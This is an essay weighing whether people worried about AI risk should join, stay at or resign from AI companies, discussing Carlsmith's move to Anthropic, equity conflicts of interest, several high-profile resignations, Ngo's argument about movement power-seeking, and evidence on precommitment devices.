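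Carlsmith's *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (November 2025) is one of the fullest accounts of this choice. He had spent nearly seven years researching risks from AI at Open Philanthropy, a large grant-maker, and was moving to Anthropic to help write the document that sets out how Claude should behave.

He thinks there is at least a 10% chance that this technology destroys humanity's whole future, and that Anthropic, his new employer, has a serious chance of playing an important part in that. In his view, nobody has an adequate plan for building superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) safely, and no private company should be able to impose such a risk on everyone. The only justification he accepts for trying to build it is that someone else might do so anyway.

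Carlsmith took the job mainly because it suits his skills and because Claude's instructions could turn out to matter in ways nobody foresees. He also wanted to see AI development up close after years of writing about it from a distance. One objection is that better instructions won't help much, because most of the danger comes from AIs that disobey them. Carlsmith gives this some weight, but he thinks an AI could also do great harm while following its instructions, and that many cases will fall somewhere in between.

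He thinks Anthropic probably does more good than harm, because the AI industry he imagines without it seems worse to him. He admits that this comparison has to account for what Anthropic's staff would otherwise be doing. He also thinks a person can do good inside a harmful organisation, although by default she will strengthen whatever it is already doing.

One reader replied that Carlsmith's post reads like a full justification for not working at Anthropic. Another answered that Carlsmith weighs the objections differently. The first reader's better point was that Carlsmith could have worked toward an international treaty to restrain every AI company, which is a kind of restraint he supports. Carlsmith says much of his uncertainty is about whether he could do more good elsewhere. He doesn't explain his thinking on this, so readers can't check how he compared Anthropic with the alternatives,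 which is the most important comparison.

### What the job could do to him

Carlsmith expects the job to put pressure on what he says, and he agreed on terms with Anthropic beforehand. Anthropic has to approve what he publishes about his work there, but he can write freely about everything else, including AI, if he makes clear that he speaks only for himself. He also keeps Anthropic's communications staff informally updated about what he plans to write on AI. If he can't do roughly the public writing he wants, he will treat that as a strong reason to leave.

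These terms can't protect him from informal pressure, such as a colleague's disappointed look, and he says it could still affect him. Readers can watch for essays that Anthropic would rather he hadn't written. They would learn less from a long silence, since he may just be busy.

The job could also change what he believes, because a company can be an echo chamber and people absorb the opinions around them. He plans to keep in touch with people who see AI differently. He doesn't rule out moving closer to his colleagues' views, since they may turn out to be right. But he published his main views before he joined, and this record may be his best protection, because readers can compare it with what he says later. For example, if he puts the chance of catastrophe at 2% in 2029, they can ask him what he learned.

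He tries to arrange his finances so that he could comfortably leave, and could comfortably see Anthropic's shares lose value. He doesn't claim this removes the risk.

His conditions for leaving are much vaguer. He thinks Anthropic may one day have to drop out of the race unilaterally, and he wishes he were more confident that it would. He is wary of counting on the company to do good things that would badly damage its business, which fits its record of giving up money but not its position. If he concludes that joining was a mistake, he hopes to admit it and leave. But he doesn't name any event in the post that would convince him to leave, and a reader asked what it would take.

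### Whether to take the shares

Another reader asked why Carlsmith was comfortable taking shares at all. The reader argued that someone whose judgement might lead a company to stop training a model shouldn't stand to lose a fortune if it does. Carlsmith replied that the conflict of interest was real, and that his best guess was that he should accept the shares for now and keep thinking about it. He wanted some of the money to give away and some to keep for security, his family and the freedom to fund his own projects.

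He also wasn't sure what the general rule should be. If only safety staff refused shares, their jobs would pay far less than jobs making models more capable, and some good researchers would take the better-paid jobs instead. A company could avoid this by paying its safety staff the same amount in cash, but an employee can't arrange that alone.

Another Anthropic employee said they had hardly ever noticed the value of their shares affecting them when they argued for something commercially costly. Someone pointed out that people don't notice everything that influences them. The employee agreed, but thought other pressures were much stronger, such as having friends at work, a secure and prestigious job, and the pleasure of being in the know. That may well be right, but it isn't a good reason to keep the shares, because the pressures add up and the shares are probably the easiest to get rid of.

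Promising to give the money away helps less than it seems to, because an employee who has pledged half of her shares to charity still wants them to be worth a lot for the charity's sake. Anthropic also matches such gifts, at three to one for relatively early employees on up to half of their shares, according to one member of staff. If such an employee owns $10 million in shares, pledges half, and the company matches the gift in shares, her charities will get $20 million and she will keep $5 million. If Anthropic then stops training and its share price halves, she will lose $2.5 million and her charities will lose $10 million. Caring more about those charities gives her more reason to dislike a pause.

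Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026. About 5,100 employees, 96% of the staff, then held shares worth more than $1 million, and about 600 of them held more than $100 million, according to 24 Chasa's *5100 служители на Anthropic станаха милионери след борсовия дебют на компанията* (2026), a Bulgarian report that cites CNN. Andrew Benson, whose firm tracks shares in private companies, said that few people had left Anthropic and that the prospect of this wealth had certainly discouraged people from leaving.

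### Four people who left

Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever led OpenAI's team for controlling superintelligent AI until May 2024. OpenAI had promised the team a fifth of the computing power the company had secured by mid-2023. When Leike left, he wrote that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power, and that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI dissolved the team within days. By the end of the month, Leike had joined Anthropic to do similar work.

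Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on governance at OpenAI, left in April 2024 because he no longer trusted the company to behave responsibly as it approached AGI. He refused to sign an agreement not to criticise it, and expected this to cost him shares worth about 85% of his family's wealth. OpenAI dropped these agreements the following month and said it wouldn't take back former employees' shares, so he seems to have lost much less than he was willing to lose. He later helped write *AI 2027* (2025), a widely read scenario in which AI development goes badly wrong.

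Mrinank Sharma led research on safeguards at Anthropic and resigned in February 2026. In a public letter, he wrote that "the world is in peril" from AI and several other crises. He also said he had repeatedly seen, in himself and in the organisation, how hard it is to let one's values govern one's actions. He gave no specific example and made no demand, and he planned to return to Britain and perhaps study poetry. How much money he gave up isn't public. His warning evidently didn't stop Anthropic from dropping its promise to pause two weeks later.

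Jacob Coxon's resignation in September 2026 drew far more attention. He was 27 and had spent three years on pre-training, the stage when a model learns from huge amounts of data, first at OpenAI and then for four months at Anthropic. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly. According to *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026), he thought staff at OpenAI hadn't really taken in the stakes, and that staff at Anthropic had but were racing anyway because they believed no rival would be as responsible.

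Mint's *Who is Jacob Coxon?* reports that Coxon first raised his concerns with his bosses and considered moving to a safety role. He decided that even safety work at Anthropic would make him feel complicit in the race. He also consulted Kokotajlo, who told him he was right to quit. Kokotajlo had left OpenAI himself, so he may have been inclined to agree.

Mills (2026) reports in *Scoop* that Coxon left Anthropic two months before any of his shares would have vested, or become his to keep. He told her that he hadn't seen Anthropic compromise on safety to outlast its competitors, but that a company under pressure to race has to cut corners. He therefore resigned mostly because of what he expected Anthropic to do.

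He still owned shares in OpenAI, so leaving the company had not ended his conflict of interest. At Stanford University in November he called the shares "blood money" and explained that he liked money, according to The Standard's *'Insane' to see AI in hands of private giants* (2026). People ridiculed him, and a few days later he promised to give the shares' full value to AI safety organisations.

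Jacob Coxon's announcement that he was resigning from Anthropic had more than 115 million views within two days. The News International's *Anthropic insider’s viral resignation reaches congress* (2026) credits it with getting three senators from opposite sides of the AI debate to support the same legislation. The speaker of New York's city council asked him to testify, according to The Straits Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing* (2026). Amodei called for a slower pace four days after the announcement, but he may already have been planning to. None of this visibly hurt Anthropic with investors, who valued it at $1.5 trillion ten weeks later. Coxon had acknowledged that his leaving wouldn't slow the race on its own, according to Indulgexpress' *Anthropic researcher resigns, makes shocking claims about superintelligence*.

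### Leaving compared with staying

Leike had the most official power of the four, but by his own account he couldn't get what he needed to use it. He left a post where he could already use less of his power for what he valued, and took his skills to a company he trusted more. OpenAI might have kept his team if he had stayed, but it probably wouldn't have given the team all the computing power it had promised.

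Coxon gave up much less influence. He was one of about 5,300 employees, and his work made models more capable, so by his own values it may have done more harm than good. Someone else will presumably do that work now, just as someone else would have taken George's job at the weapons laboratory. The influence he lost was whatever he could have had in a safety role, which is hard to estimate because he had been there for only four months.

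Kokotajlo's departure had the clearest result, because OpenAI changed its practice on exit agreements after he refused to sign one. He could hardly have prompted that change by staying, since the agreement applied only to people who left.

The effect of Coxon's resignation depended partly on people who stayed, because Coxon was a recent hire and would have been easier to dismiss without their support. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote publicly that Coxon was right. He put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%, and said that Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for making superintelligence safe. Samuel Marks, who leads another team there, wrote that more senior employees were more worried. Nolan points out that people had resigned with similar warnings before, but that this time important staff still at the company confirmed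 some of them.

Hubinger and Marks also show that an employee can stay and still object in public, which the silent official in the foreign ministry never tried. In July, more than 1,300 employees of the leading AI companies had done something milder by signing a letter that called for tools to slow down automated AI development. But their employers allowed these statements, and it is easier to speak about a general danger than to criticise a particular launch.

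An employee deciding whether to stay or resign publicly can try to estimate how much good each would do. Suppose she does 3 units of good a year from inside, while resigning would do 10 units at once and let her do 1 unit a year from outside. Staying then does more good in total after five years. But if the share of her values she retains falls by ten percentage points a year, and the good she does inside falls with it, staying never catches up.

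She could also stay for three years and then resign. She would do about 7.7 units of good inside, and resigning would bring the total to 17.7, compared with 13 if she left at the start. But this plan works only if she still resigns after three years. If the chance of that is below about 54%, she does better to leave now. These figures are invented, but her real chance of resigning is worth estimating honestly, since three more years of salary and shares will make it harder for her to go.

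If everyone who worries about AI leaves, only people who don't worry about it will be left to make the decisions. Repeated resignations may also get less attention, unless each brings new facts. In his announcement, which Yeniçağ's *Kan donduran Aİ itirafi* gives in Turkish, Coxon urged researchers to use the moment to demand different conditions instead of keeping their heads down, so he wasn't simply telling them to quit.

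### A movement that gathers power

The wider AI safety movement faces this choice too, because it seeks influence for a purpose. Richard Ngo, who worked at OpenAI when he wrote about this in 2024, called the movement "structurally power-seeking", meaning that it tends to do things that greatly increase its power, whatever its members' motives. It raises a lot of money, places people in governments and companies, recruits students, and prefers to hire and fund people who share its concerns. Ngo thinks it does this more than most advocacy groups because it cares so much about results, feels that time is short, and focuses on elites.

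He argues that the world resists people who gather power, and often ignores their stated reasons. This is sensible, since people who want power can usually find a noble reason for it afterwards. He expects the resistance to get worse as more people realise how much control over AI is worth, because the struggle for it will attract people who are extremely good at winning such struggles. He recommends informing the public, building institutions that stop anyone from gaining too much power, and caring more about whether decision-makers are competent than about whether they already agree with the movement. He also warns against thinking it is your job to make sure everything goes well. That belief makes you want to control other people, and when they resist, you become more worried and try to control them more.

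The break-even formula assumes a person keeps the power she gains, but Ngo's argument suggests that opponents can take much of it away. Suppose a campaign group doubles its budget from $10 million to $20 million, and companies that used to ignore it start spending $12 million a year to defeat it. If each dollar spent against the group cancels one of its own, the group is left with the equivalent of $8 million, less than it started with, even though its values haven't changed.

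Critics replied that Ngo's employer, OpenAI, was seeking far more power than any group in history, and that much of what he called power-seeking was an attempt to stop the company. Ngo added a note about where he worked. He also said that AI companies are strongly power-seeking, but that everybody knows this and distrusts them accordingly. This answers the charge that he had forgotten about the companies, but it doesn't settle what the movement should do, because OpenAI won't become less powerful if its critics raise less money.

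Another critic thought the label "power-seeking" was too broad, since it would apply to someone who goes to a networking event to find a job in housing policy. Ngo answered that going to one event isn't power-seeking, but taking every chance to pitch oneself to the most powerful people in the room is. He thought individuals can often learn to gain power without provoking much resistance, but movements mostly can't. In his view, a movement has to recruit people who are good at politics, and they weaken its habit of seeking the truth. If he is right, a movement that gathers power can lose some of its values as well as some of its power.

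It is hard to test whether power-seeking causes the resistance. In a later discussion, someone who agreed with Ngo asked why California's SB 1047 had been so controversial when people had barely discussed much stricter AI bills. Others replied that AI companies always had commercial reasons to oppose regulation, and that they attack whoever seems likely to win. Both explanations fit the facts, because nobody needs to fight a strict bill that isn't going to pass. A better test would compare bills that were equally strict and equally likely to pass, but only some of which had the movement's support.

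### Money on its way

That discussion took place under Abraham Rowe's essay *Reflections on Anthropic and EA* (2026), which appeared about six months before Anthropic's shares began trading. Rowe had felt uneasy in 2022, when large sums of Bankman-Fried's money were going to effective altruism (EA), and had drafted a warning that he never published. He says that almost anyone who sounded like an effective altruist could get a project funded then. By the time he wrote the essay, people expected large donations from Anthropic's staff, and he felt standards slipping again.

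He had turned down well-paid jobs that offered a vague promise of influence, and was leaving his own job to start a charity with a narrow, concrete aim. Friends and colleagues kept hinting that this was a mistake. Someone told him that moving to San Francisco would multiply his influence over the future by 10 to 1,000. So he tried imagining the tempting jobs without the extra pay and the closeness to power, and found they lost all their appeal.

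Rowe's test shows what attracts a person to a job, but a job can be attractive for bad reasons and still do a lot of good. One reply said that people may disagree with him about what does the most good, and that it would be better to argue about specific projects than general feelings. Rowe largely allows for this. He thinks the new money will probably do good overall, he considers Anthropic a legitimate company, not another FTX, and he wonders whether he just fits in less well than before.

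Another commenter doubted that money had corrupted many people. Most of the people the commenter knew who had gone to work on making AI more capable had been comfortable with such work from the start, which would be a selection effect. Among those who regretted it, the most common story was that they knew they disagreed with the company's leaders but thought leaving would be even worse. Thomson's officials reasoned the same way during the Vietnam war. The commenter thought the best way to prevent such regrets would be to give people somewhere to go when they realise that a colleague is corrupt.

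Someone else objected that thoughtful people who had been corrupted would have thoughtful reasons for what they did, so people asking for clear examples might never find any. That is true, but they would also find none if nobody had been corrupted. Rowe has better evidence for a smaller claim, that people have begun to spend their time differently. He says many people he knows now spend more time trying to influence Anthropic's staff than working out how to do good. The most common measure of such work is probably the amount of money moved, and a commenter asked the movement not to judge itself by that, since moving money is easier than making sure it is used well.

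Anthropic's employees together hold at least $84 billion in shares, according to figures reported after the shares began trading. If they gave away a tenth of that, charities would receive more than $8 billion, and many people would have a reason to befriend the employees.

### Precautions, and the evidence for them

Someone who joins an AI company despite the risk to her values can write down the conditions under which she would leave. *Implementation Intentions and Goal Achievement* (Gollwitzer and Sheeran, 2006) combined 94 tests of plans of the form "if this happens, I will do that", and found that such plans improved people's success at reaching their goals by about 0.65 standard deviations. But most of these goals were ones people still wanted when the time came, such as exercising more. An employee whose values have drifted may no longer want to leave, in which case a written plan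 won't do much.

She can also keep her spending low enough that she can afford to leave. Savings of $400,000 would support her for five years without a salary if she spends $80,000 a year, but for only one year if she spends $400,000. The savings shouldn't be in her employer's shares, which may fall just when she has something alarming to report. There is evidence that money keeps people in their jobs. *The Retention Effects of Unvested Equity* (Torsten Jochem, Tomislav Ladika and Zacharias Sautner, 2018) found that when companies let their executives' share options vest early because of a change in accounting rules, more chief executives chose to leave. Unvested shares still attract someone who spends little, but refusing them is less frightening.

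A third precaution is to let an outsider judge whether she has met her conditions for leaving. The outsider should have known her before she took the job and should gain nothing from either answer. Who chooses and pays a judge seems to matter a lot. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), Esther Duflo and colleagues report an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories normally hired their own pollution auditors. When the auditors were assigned at random and paid from a central fund, they falsely reported far fewer factories as clean, and the factories polluted less. An employee's friend has a harder task than these auditors, because she can't show him confidential documents and he may have to rely on her account.

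Finally, she can set dates by which she must use some of her influence. For example, she might decide to object to the company's lobbying at the June staff meeting and tell a friend, who can ask in July how it went. In *Procrastination of Enjoyable Experiences*, Suzanne Shu and Ayelet Gneezy (2010) gave people vouchers for a pastry shop. Of those with three weeks to use them, 31% did, compared with 6% of those with two months. The study was small and involved a pleasant task. People probably need a deadline even more for an unpleasant one, such as speaking up against their boss.

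None of these studies followed people who were trying to keep their values in a powerful job, so they are indirect evidence at best. *Put Your Money Where Your Butt Is* (2010), by Xavier Giné, Dean Karlan and Jonathan Zinman, comes closest to testing a commitment that combines a clear condition, money at stake, an outside judge and a date. They offered smokers in the Philippines a savings account that they would forfeit if they failed a urine test for nicotine after six months. Only 11% accepted, and smokers who got the offer were about three percentage points more likely to pass. The effect was small, and there is no comparable test for whether someone has stopped caring about AI safety.

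Rigid rules can also go wrong. Suppose an employee wrote in 2023 that she would resign if Anthropic ever dropped its promise to pause. She would have left on 24 February 2026, two days before the company refused the defence department's demands at great risk to itself. She might still have been right to go, but she would have decided without important evidence about her employer. A company that knows its employees' conditions for resigning can stay just short of them. And a rule covers only what its author thought of, so an employee may stay through something much worse because her rule didn't mention it.

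False alarms are likely even with a good rule. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a company has gone badly wrong, and that her condition would be met in 80% of such cases and 10% of the others. One in three resignations under the rule would then be a mistake. She can reduce this risk by promising instead to take a month off when the condition is met, put the case to her outside judge, and resign unless she persuades him that she should stay. The rule keeps some of its force because she has to convince somebody who doesn't own any shares.

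### What precautions cost

Most precautions cost some power. A researcher who insists on publishing freely may not get into the most sensitive meetings, and one who refuses shares has less money to give away. Suppose a set of precautions costs her 30% of her power but raises her retained share from 0.5 to 0.8. Her position is then worth

$$0.7 \times 0.8 = 0.56$$

which is better than 0.5. In general, giving up a fraction c of one's power to raise the share from S to S′ pays if

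$$c < 1 - \frac{S}{S'}$$

In this case she could give up as much as 37.5%. If her share would have been 0.8 anyway and the precautions raised it only to 0.9, she should give up no more than about 11%.

This assumes that the precautions work, and there is little evidence that they do. If they fail, she loses the power and her share stays the same. The table shows how likely the precautions must be to work before they are worth taking.

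| Power given up | Share would rise from 0.5 to 0.8 | Share would rise from 0.8 to 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 3% | 16% |
| 10% | 19% | 89% |
| 30% | 71% | Never worth it |

She should write down her conditions, publish her views before she starts and ask an old friend to question her twice a year, even if she doubts that this will help, because doing all three would reduce her power by perhaps 2%. Keeping her spending low would also sacrifice little power, at least before she buys the house. Refusing shares or turning down a senior post could easily reduce her power by 30%, so she should do that only if she is fairly confident that it will protect her and thinks that she would otherwise lose about half of her purpose.

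Most people who join an AI company to make it safer will probably place themselves in the right-hand column, where burdensome precautions look wasteful. Some of them will be right, but their confidence is poor evidence of that, so before signing they would do well to ask the old friend which column he would put them in.
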